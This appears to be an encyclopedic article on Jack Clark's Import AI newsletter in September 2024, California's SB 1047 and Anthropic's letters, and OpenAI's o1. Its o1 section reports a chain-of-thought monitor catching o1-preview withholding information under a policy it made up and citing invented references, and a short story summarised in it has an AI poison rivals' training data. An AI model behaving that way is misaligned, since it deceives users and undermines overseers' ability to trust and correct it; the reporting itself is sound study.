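# Import AI in September 2024: OpenAI's o1 and the SB 1047 veto

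## Jack Clark's newsletter and its two issues of September 2024

Import AI is Jack Clark's newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) research. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sends it out through Substack and posts copies on a personal blog. It had two issues in September 2024. Neither discusses OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, or SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. OpenAI released o1 that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

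A typical issue has about half a dozen items. Each sums up a paper, a new model or an essay, and most include a paragraph headed "Why this matters", where Clark gives an opinion. The last item, "Tech Tales", is a very short science fiction story by Clark, followed by a list of the ideas behind it. On the newsletter's Substack page, Clark describes it as a weekly that aims to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. Clark's *About*, an undated biography on the blog, puts the readership at 70,000 a week.

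Lake (2026) reports in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* that Clark earned a degree in English literature and creative writing, covered technology for The Register and Bloomberg, joined OpenAI in 2016, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He was policy director at OpenAI and, in 2024, head of policy at Anthropic. He therefore wrote the September 2024 issues while working for a competitor of OpenAI that had written to Newsom about SB 1047 in August.

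The blog biography still gives Clark's outdated 2024 title. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) dates the change to 11 March 2026, when Anthropic combined three of its research teams into the Anthropic Institute, put Clark in charge and made him head of public benefit. *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) used the new title in September 2026, as did Lake on 24 November. Lake also cites a Forbes valuation of Clark's stake in Anthropic at $23.1 billion, which is a reason to keep that interest in mind when reading the newsletter's judgments of rival firms.

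### The calendar

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 September | Import AI 384 |
| 12 September | OpenAI releases o1 |
| 16 September | Import AI 385 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 October | Import AI 386 |

The issue numbers are consecutive, so no issue is missing. All three issues came out on a Monday, and a strictly weekly newsletter would also have appeared on 9, 23 and 30 September. Clark's blog has two copies of each September issue, one of them apparently the Substack text, with the same items in both.

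Clark gave no reason in *Import AI 385* or *Import AI 386* for the three-week gap after 16 September. Clark came closest at the top of *Import AI 387*, expressing a preference for a short issue every week over saving up sections for a fuller, less frequent one. Clark was explaining the length of issue 387 and did not mention September.

### Issue 384

Both of the month's big stories concerned how much computation an AI model uses, and at what stage. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations developers use to make a model. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to produce an answer. SB 1047 defined the models it covered partly by their training compute, while o1 drew attention to how extra inference compute could improve a model's answers.

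The opening item of issue 384 illustrates the difference between training and inference. GameNGen, a system from Google, generates the video game DOOM frame by frame with a neural network and no conventional game code. Google recorded one AI system as it learned to play DOOM, then trained a second on the recordings to produce the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 384*, reports that training used 128 of Google's AI chips, whereas the finished model runs on a single chip at 20 frames a second. Training is done once, while inference uses a much smaller amount of computing for every second that somebody plays. Ten people shown short clips of the simulation beside clips of the real game identified the real one 58 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

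In another item, Clark compares the computing used to train two models. Facebook trained the largest of its Sapiens vision models, which analyse images of people, on 1,024 chips for 18 days, or 442,368 chip-hours. The largest Llama 3 language model took 30.84 million chip-hours, about seventy times as many.

The item with most to do with AI risk is about the human brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at a rate of about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignore variations that make no difference to the task, and convert the result into bits. An expert typist produces 120 words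 a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Slow finger movements might explain that figure, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that hardly depend on movement. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a champion who inspects it for some 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards works out at 18 bits per second, and the record for binary digits at 5. The six million colour receptors of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Clark presents as the best available explanation the idea that thought inherited its design from simple animals that followed a scent through the sea and had only one path to choose at a time. Zheng and Meister do propose this, but they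 regard the gap as unexplained because nobody has shown what in the brain's wiring imposes the limit.

Clark calls the difference in speed between human and machine thought "the best argument for AI risk". He draws on an analogy from Zheng and Meister's paper, in which a snail manages well where threats arrive slowly but is run over when it crosses a highway, although no driver means to harm it. Roads now suit humans, who process 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister expect machines that think at kilobits per second to take over the roads, and advise people to stay off them when that happens, as snails should now. Clark applies the point to AI in general, and endorses a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that much of the danger from AI systems comes from how much faster than people they may think. If that is right, a person overseeing such a system could be too slow to step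 in.

The human side of this comparison has held up fairly well. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would raise it enormously. But Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and overseeing AI requires conscious decisions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a measurement of about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages. This differs from the estimate by a factor of four, which is small compared with the gap of eight orders of magnitude between sensory input and behavioural output.

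The part of the argument about machines has less support. Zheng and Meister did not measure any AI system by the method they used on typists, and they mention the kilobits figure only in passing. The argument also needs the premise that the system's goals differ somewhat from those of the people around it, because speed is not harmful in a system that does what people want. Clark supplied that premise two weeks later in issue 385, in a short note on *That Alien Message*, a cartoon about an AI that wipes out humanity. He wrote that a slight mismatch with human values could compound quickly in a system that thinks so much faster than its makers.

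A shorter item in issue 384 covers effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a loose online movement that favours rapid AI progress and opposes regulation. Clark, summarising an essay in the magazine The Latecomer, traces the movement to the philosopher Nick Land and thinks it got much of Land wrong. Followers of e/acc expect a bright future with humans in charge, so they object to whatever holds technology back. Land also favours acceleration, but he regards capitalism and AI as the same thing at two stages of growth, with humans as components that the system will eventually do without. Clark calls the e/acc view hubristic and Land's nihilistic. This item is the closest either September issue comes to the dispute over AI regulation, and it names no bill.

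Two other items are relevant to whether governments can control who trains large models. When chips train a model together, each processes part of the data, and after every step they must combine their results so that all of them hold the same updated model. This requires very fast connections, so developers normally keep the chips close together. Nous Research, an AI start-up, reported that its DisTrO method cut the data exchanged between chips 857-fold when training a language model with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model scored as well as a conventionally trained one, and sometimes slightly better. Nous thought a reduction of 1,000 to 3,000 times was possible, which would be enough to train models over household internet connections.

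Clark said he was unsure whether DisTrO was "a big deal" or "a nothingburger", and the test was small enough to justify his doubt. The model learned from 105 billion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7.6 × 10^20 operations, very little compared with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. In issue 387, covering a similar project by the company Prime Intellect, Clark explained why distributed training matters for policy. Much AI policy assumes that a government can control the most advanced models by monitoring large, centralised clusters of computers, and training spread over many sites would undermine that assumption. Clark added that frontier training runs had passed 500 billion parameters, so the method was still far from frontier scale.

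The other item concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company then little known outside the field. US export controls kept Nvidia's H100 chips out of China, and DeepSeek had built a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2 from 10,000 of the older A100 chips. It connected them through PCIe, a standard computer connection, and wrote its own software to manage the traffic between them. DeepSeek reported that the cluster did the matrix arithmetic that dominates AI training at about 83% of the speed of Nvidia's own A100 machines, for 60% of the chip cost and energy. That is nearly 40% more arithmetic per dollar spent on chips.

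Clark predicted from this that within a couple of years Chinese companies would regularly show better utilisation of their chips than Western labs, in both published and informally known figures. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run uses. That period ended in the autumn of 2026, but the prediction remains open because it is hard to test. A fair test needs regular figures from both sides, for models of similar size on comparable chips, and outsiders cannot check figures that are known only informally. Fire-Flyer 2 is not early confirmation, since it saved money at some loss of speed. Huawei's new number format for training, covered in issue 386, fits the same pattern of careful engineering but does not provide a comparison of utilisation either.

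The issue closes with a story, "The Messages Of Our First", in which future AI systems look back on the notes that early models wrote, at their users' request, for their successors.

### Issue 385

Four days after the release of o1, the longest item in the newsletter was about an experiment on memory. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery at a shop. After a few minutes of Pac-Man as a distraction, the researchers assigned them at random to four groups of 50:

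- The control group went on without any questioning.
- The survey group filled in an online form of 25 yes/no questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", when the robbers had come on foot.
- The pre-scripted chatbot group got the same questions one at a time from what the researchers described to them as an AI police chatbot.
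- The generative chatbot group got the same questions from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which had instructions to affirm answers that accepted a false detail and often to elaborate on them.

When a witness said yes to the camera question, the generative chatbot told them that this was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. Everyone then answered 25 follow-up questions on a seven-point scale, and did so again a week later. The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards yes on one of the five false details.

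| Group | False memories out of five, same day | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

On the day, the generative chatbot produced over three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. A chatbot as such made little difference: the pre-scripted one did not differ significantly from the online form. What set the generative version apart was the flattering, detailed confirmation. After a week its effect had held steady, but the control group had drifted into errors of its own, so the ratio between the two fell from 3.4 to 1.8. Confidence in the false memories, on a scale from 0 to 3, was still higher in the generative group after a week, at 1.12 against 0.68 for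 the control group. (Clark writes that the second test came "weeks" later. It was one week.)

Clark titles the lesson "automated cultural repression". He imagines language models drawing a whole population into engaging conversations that corrupt its memory of recent events, and he quotes Orwell on controlling the past. He warns that the method will only get stronger and that talking avatars are still to come.

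The experiment supports part of this. It shows that a system instructed to mislead can plant false details in a short conversation, and that the details last a week. No human interviewer flattered witnesses in the same way, so the experiment cannot show that AI is better at this than a person would be. The case for alarm depends more on how easily software could repeat the process millions of times. The memories were also of minor details in a stranger's robbery, seen once on video. A regime trying to change memories of events that a whole country lived through would also have to deal with photographs, records and other witnesses. Chan and colleagues worried mainly about police interviews, courts and clinics.

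Later work by the same team gives some support to Clark's expectation about richer media. The MIT Media Lab describes two experiments from 2025. In one, with 200 participants, AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs led to about twice as many false recollections as the unedited pictures. In the other, with 180 participants, a chatbot that slipped falsehoods into a discussion of an article misled people more than a misleading written summary did. Neither study tested a spoken conversation with an avatar.

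The issue opens with a more hopeful view of talking to machines. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, a paper by researchers at Cambridge, Princeton, MIT and several other institutions, sets out what an AI system would need to serve as a "thought partner". It covers five kinds of joint work (planning, learning, deliberation, making sense of data, and creating things) and lists the obstacles in each. In planning, for example, the system has to infer reliably what its partner is trying to achieve. In deliberation, it has to keep a diversity of opinions in play and reason in ways that people can verify. The paper's central claim is that a good partner builds a model of the person as well as of the world. Clark agrees that AI will need to work with people as a peer to have real influence. The memory experiment gives a reason for care, because a partner that understands someone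 well and always agrees with them could be even more effective at what the generative chatbot did. The paper's thought partner differs from such a system because it must offer verifiable reasoning and diverse opinions.

Smaller items cover a video tool from the company Runway that redraws the game Fortnite in other visual styles, and Chai-1, a model from the start-up Chai Discovery that predicts the structure of molecules. Chai-1 scored 77% on a standard test, compared with 76% for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3.

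The closing story, "Sophon Game Theory", is about a race between AI labs. Its title alludes to Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which aliens use devices called sophons to stop science on Earth from advancing. The narrator's lab builds the first very strong AI and uses it to keep others from building one. The AI designs text that rival labs' filters will rate highly but that secretly limits how far any model trained on it can improve. A trial model trained on this text does well on benchmarks, then breaks down after a few rounds of learning from its own output. The lab spreads the text across popular websites and waits for its competitors to collect it. It then discovers that they have been doing the same. Its own next model is still improving but may be reaching a limit too. The narrator ends by wondering whether the lab was ever first.

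## The California bill SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter of August 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 to reduce the risk of catastrophes involving the most capable AI models. The California Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August, and Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it. Before the bill passed, Anthropic, where Clark was head of policy, wrote two letters about it. In July it asked for changes, and in August it assessed the amended version.

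### Which models and harms the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of a "covered model". Until 2027, a new model had to meet two conditions to count as one:

- Its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations.
- That computing cost more than $100 million, at average cloud prices when training began.

The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned an existing covered model, or trained it further on new data, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The DisTrO test that Clark described in issue 384 used about 1/130,000 of 10^26 operations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) thought the threshold probably excluded the large models of the day but expected it to cover the next generation.

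The bill required California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to update the number of operations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The governor would choose five of the board's nine members and the legislature four, and none could have a financial stake in a company the board regulated.

Neither body could change the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. This limit would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. A training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If the price of computing halves, the same run costs $50 million and falls outside the bill. GovOps could have narrowed the law by raising the number of operations, but it could not have extended the law to new models that cost less than $100 million to train.

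The bill aimed to prevent four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
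- other grave harms of comparable severity

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could promptly shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The SSP had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The developer chose the tests, but the plan had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The public would see a redacted copy, and the state's Attorney General could ask for the full one.

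The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, would not have needed a way to shut down other people's copies.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it judged that risk itself and did not have to apply for a licence.

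Other duties in the bill would have continued for as long as the model was in use. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a senior executive would have signed an annual compliance statement. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights (its parameters) and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

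Employees could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the company could not stop or punish them. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It applied to warnings about any dangerous AI model, even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill and the employer had broken no law.

The bill also required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, and to assess whether those customers intended to train one. The smallest cluster in this category could perform 10^20 operations per second, so it would need at least 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the training threshold.

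The Attorney General could sue over violations. A developer's first violation could cost up to 10% of the price of the computing used to train the model, and later ones up to 30%. For the cheapest covered model, that meant about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek injunctive relief, a court order to do something or stop doing it, even if the violation had caused no harm. Calvin argued on behalf of the bill's supporters in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing California law already reserved such orders for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

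### Anthropic's July letter

The version Anthropic first commented on was stricter. It let the state seek large penalties from a developer with inadequate precautions even if nothing had gone wrong, and it created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to help set the standards. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent a "Support if Amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed it. Anthropic would not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes listed in the letter.

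Anthropic mainly wanted the bill to rely less on pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action by the state against a developer before any harm has occurred, and more on liability for harm done. Under its proposal, companies that spent over $100 million training a model would have to publish an SSP, but they would decide what was in it. The state could act in advance only if a company failed to publish or follow its SSP, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a substandard SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

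Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting its own SSP, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. An agency with no experience of building frontier models might write the wrong practices into its standards. Anthropic justified liability for other people's misuse by contrasting AI models with laptops. A court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. A developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable steps against them.

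This plan has a weakness, because liability deters only companies that expect to pay damages. Anthropic hoped to win over people who doubted the risks, since they could skip the precautions "at their own peril". But a developer that thinks a catastrophe is impossible has little reason to fear being held liable for one. Most of the harm in a catastrophe would also fall on other people, and a court cannot recover more than a company has.

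### The amendments and the complaint about them

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill as passed.

| Anthropic's request in July | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but GovOps took over its work on compute thresholds, safety guidance and auditing |
| Restrict pre-harm enforcement | Partly adopted: penalties required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions did not |
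| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing and models | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the SSP | Rejected, with simpler rules for contractors |
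| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected |

The amendments also changed the standard developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe to "reasonable care". Calvin explained the new standard as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. In TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener acknowledged that Anthropic had not got everything it asked for, but called the changes he had accepted "very reasonable".

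Critics complained that Anthropic had weakened the bill. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog listed looser legal liability among the changes the company had recommended. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, likened Anthropic's July proposal to barring the US drug regulator from requiring clinical trials. Russell Wald of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, also criticized the amendments, describing them in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) as "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities or open-source developers.

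Anthropic got the bill weakened in one important respect. The state could no longer fine a developer for carelessness that had neither hurt anyone nor created an imminent danger. The final text still allowed penalties for imminent risks and for injuries far short of a catastrophe, as well as injunctions before any harm. Some reports exaggerated the change. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, for example, said the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

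Tegmark's comparison is also imperfect, because a drug company needs the regulator's approval before it sells a drug, while SB 1047 required no such approval even before the amendments. Still, Anthropic's argument about uncertain science works better against detailed rules than against penalties for negligence. A state can let developers choose their tests and still fine one that does hardly any testing. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it was one of the few companies the bill would have regulated.

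### The letter of 21 August

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the second letter, which went to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) judged in the letter that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". It placed the amended bill halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, which roughly matches the table.

Anthropic saw three main benefits:

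- **Public and truthful SSPs.** Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had similar plans, but some companies had none or were vague about theirs. Nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results.
- **A clearer standard of care.** The bill clarified that developers could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, and tied their liability to the quality of their SSPs.
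- **Investment in safety science.** Because SSPs would count in court, companies would have a reason to study the risks of their models as well as making them more capable.

Anthropic objected first to the audits. GovOps could only advise developers on their SSPs, but it could issue binding rules for auditors, who had to check compliance with the whole bill, including the loosely defined duty of reasonable care. Anthropic worried that the state might end up enforcing its own idea of good practice through the auditors. The company did not expect this but found the wording ambiguous. It also objected that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and repeated its July complaints about the cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline and whistleblower terms it considered open to abuse. It thought companies could manage all this if the state showed restraint.

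The rest of the letter concerned AI regulation in general. Anthropic thought serious misuse of AI in areas such as biology and cyberattacks might be possible within one to three years. It also thought that best practices might be settled enough for detailed rules in two to three years. On those estimates, the danger could arrive before anyone knew what rules to write, and Anthropic's answer was a law that could adapt quickly. It set three requirements for any such law:

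1. Companies must be open about their safety practices, so that the public can check whether they follow them.
2. Companies must have an incentive to make their plans effective, for example through liability or insurance rules. Otherwise a company could publish a feeble plan and risk nothing worse than public disapproval.
3. The law must do as little collateral damage as possible. Anthropic blamed part of the opposition to SB 1047 on supporters who had attended to this too late.

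### OpenAI and the academic supporters

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security and that the federal government has the expertise to handle them. He said state laws would create a patchwork of rules and leave states competing for scarce specialists. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He accepted a role for states on narrower issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

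Wiener replied, in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. That is nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the SSPs and the Board of Frontier Models only to say that such matters should be left to the federal government. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be the better regulator in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Kwon pointed to several federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and improve AI education, but none would require developers to have a safety plan.

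Two weeks earlier, on 7 August, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had written in support of SB 1047. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no licence and relied on companies to assess their own risks. They were describing the bill before its amendments, the version Anthropic had found too heavy. Bengio (2024) defended the bill again in Fortune on 15 August as a "light touch" first step.

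The professors also rejected the fear that companies would leave California. The bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, so moving away would not exempt a company. A company could still withhold its models from the state, as Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren had warned, but the professors thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety testing.

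Some employees disagreed with their employers. On 9 September, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that current and former staff of leading AI companies had said in a statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for those companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms.

### What Clark had said

Clark played a small public part in the debate. McKay reports in *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill* that Clark shared the August letter on social media, commenting that it "isn't an endorsement" but a view of the bill's costs and benefits. In the same thread, Clark said SB 1047 was divisive because it raised hard questions, such as how to make companies safer without stifling them.

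That caution matches what he had been writing in the newsletter. Earlier in 2024, Clark wrote in *Import AI 377* that in public he was often confused or unsure about policy, partly as a reaction to overconfident people in the field. In the same discussion, he praised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, for stating its position so plainly. He promised to try to state his own position just as bluntly.

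Clark's longest piece on regulation from those months is an essay in issue 375 about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, while he worked there. OpenAI first released only part of it because it feared misuse. Clark found that the misuses OpenAI had predicted happened, but later than expected, with much better models and less effect. He also doubted that holding back such a model could have worked for long. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 five years later.

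A similar fall in cost would have limited what SB 1047 could do. The bill would have covered the first company to spend $100 million developing a dangerous capability, but not a company that reproduced it for $500,000 five years later.

The essay does not name SB 1047, but some of it applies to the bill as it stood before August. Clark argued that governments rarely give back powers, and that people should treat the power structures in AI regulation as dangerous in themselves. He increasingly disagreed with proposals for licences, a worldwide pause, and new "state-level bureaucracies" that put compliance barriers in the way of releasing models. In July, Anthropic objected to the Frontier Model Division on much the same grounds. The policy he still felt sure of was for governments to monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. He also conceded that if AI kept improving as he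 expected, "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary.

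## OpenAI's o1 and how Import AI came to cover it

On 12 September 2024, when Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign SB 1047, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. o1-preview was an early version of a stronger model, o1, which OpenAI described that day but did not release until December. o1-mini was a faster version that did particularly well at coding. Import AI first discussed the models in issue 387, which followed the 7 October issue.

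### How the models worked

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further for particular kinds of work. For o1, this second stage included large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems and training strengthened whatever had led to good results.

OpenAI trained o1's chain of thought in this way, meaning the text the model writes while working towards an answer. People already knew that ordinary models did better if asked to think step by step. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* points out that o1 applied the idea during training as well as when answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the first was failing. OpenAI did not disclose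 the size of the models, the amount of computing or the method of scoring attempts.

OpenAI did publish two charts of o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam. One showed accuracy rising with the computing used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the computing used for each answer. Both plotted computing on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount by the same factor, so each further gain in accuracy needed a much larger increase in computing than the last.

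### The results

The exam was the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem test for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States. The table gives the scores from OpenAI's appendix.

| Model | One attempt per problem | Most common answer from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

(The main text of the post puts GPT-4o at 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, without explaining the difference.)

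With one attempt at each of the 15 problems, o1 solved 11.1 on average. With 64 attempts at each, it solved 12.5. When OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts and used a separately trained scoring function to choose among them, o1 solved 13.9, or 93%, which would have placed it among the top 500 students in the country.

Taking 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score by only four percentage points, so repetition alone cannot explain o1's lead. Most of the lead came from the new training and the long chains of thought it produced. But even a single attempt by o1 used a lot of inference compute, because OpenAI ran these tests at the highest setting for thinking time. The headline figures also came from a model that the public could not yet use. The released o1-preview solved fewer than half the problems on the first attempt.

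The effect of extra attempts was clearer in a programming contest. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose which 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field, while submitting candidates at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any method of choosing, enough for a gold medal, so the model could already write gold-medal programs but the system could not reliably pick them out.

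Outsiders were impressed but had reservations. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that it was surprisingly hard to invent puzzles that o1 could not solve. The models correctly answered, for instance, that 20 pairs of dice cannot add up to 250, because the most they can show is 240. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on its own reasoning test, found that the models scored only modestly on it. People who compared answers for OpenAI preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

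### The hidden chain of thought and the two system cards

OpenAI showed o1's users a model-written summary of the chain of thought instead of the original. It justified this partly on safety grounds. OpenAI hoped to monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating its user. Training the chain of thought to follow OpenAI's policies might have taught the model to leave out such signs, so OpenAI decided not to do so, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text that resulted. It also cited competitive advantage, presumably because rivals could have trained their own models on the reasoning.

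OpenAI taught its o1 models its safety rules and how to reason about them. On a set of difficult prompts, including attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, o1-preview answered safely 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with its major models. Under the rules it applied to o1, OpenAI rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower. In the September card, it rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium overall, with medium ratings for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low ratings for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. *o1* (2024), an article on the LifeArchitect site, quotes the card on tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, which found o1-preview better than GPT-4o at reasoning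 about itself and about others.

In the system card for the full o1, released on 5 December, OpenAI (2024) described a first attempt at monitoring chains of thought. A GPT-4o model read o1-preview's reasoning and answers on about 100,000 artificial prompts and flagged 0.17% of them as deceptive. In about half of the flagged cases, o1-preview withheld information because of a policy it had made up. In others, it gave references that its own chain of thought indicated were invented. OpenAI found no case of deception for any purpose other than satisfying the user's request.

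The true rate could well be higher than 0.17%. The monitor had been right 92% of the time on a small set of examples. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest answers, it would have flagged about 8,000 of the 100,000, but it flagged only 180, so its mistakes were more likely to be deceptions it missed. The method also works only if a chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer, which OpenAI called an open research question.

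### What Clark wrote about o1

Clark covered o1 through tests that other people had run. Issue 387 opened with GSM-Symbolic, an Apple study of whether language models reason or merely remember. The researchers took questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and turned them into templates. In a question about Sophie, her nephew and his toys, for example, the names, the relative and the numbers could all be changed. A model that understands the problem should do as well on the new versions as on the original. A second test, GSM-NoOp, added a detail that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

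Every model did worse on the altered questions, and the irrelevant details cut some scores by as much as 65%. Small open models' scores fell most. GPT-4o and o1-mini were much steadier on the templates, and o1-preview lost least on the second test. Apple's researchers took the results as a reason to doubt that language models reason. Clark called them "a very optimistic sign". He thought small models had overfitted to the famous test, while the largest might "really exhibit some crude reasoning".

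His reading fits the scores. He attributed the difference to size, but the comparison cannot establish that, because o1-preview also differed from the other models in its training and in how long it took to answer.

The next issue, *Import AI 388*, gave a reason to doubt the emphasis on size. Clark described Omni-Math, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems that Chinese researchers compiled because models could already solve nearly all the problems in older tests. Most models solved about 30% or fewer, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Clark's company, which solved 26.2%. o1-preview solved 52.5%, while o1-mini, a smaller version built for speed, solved 60.5%.

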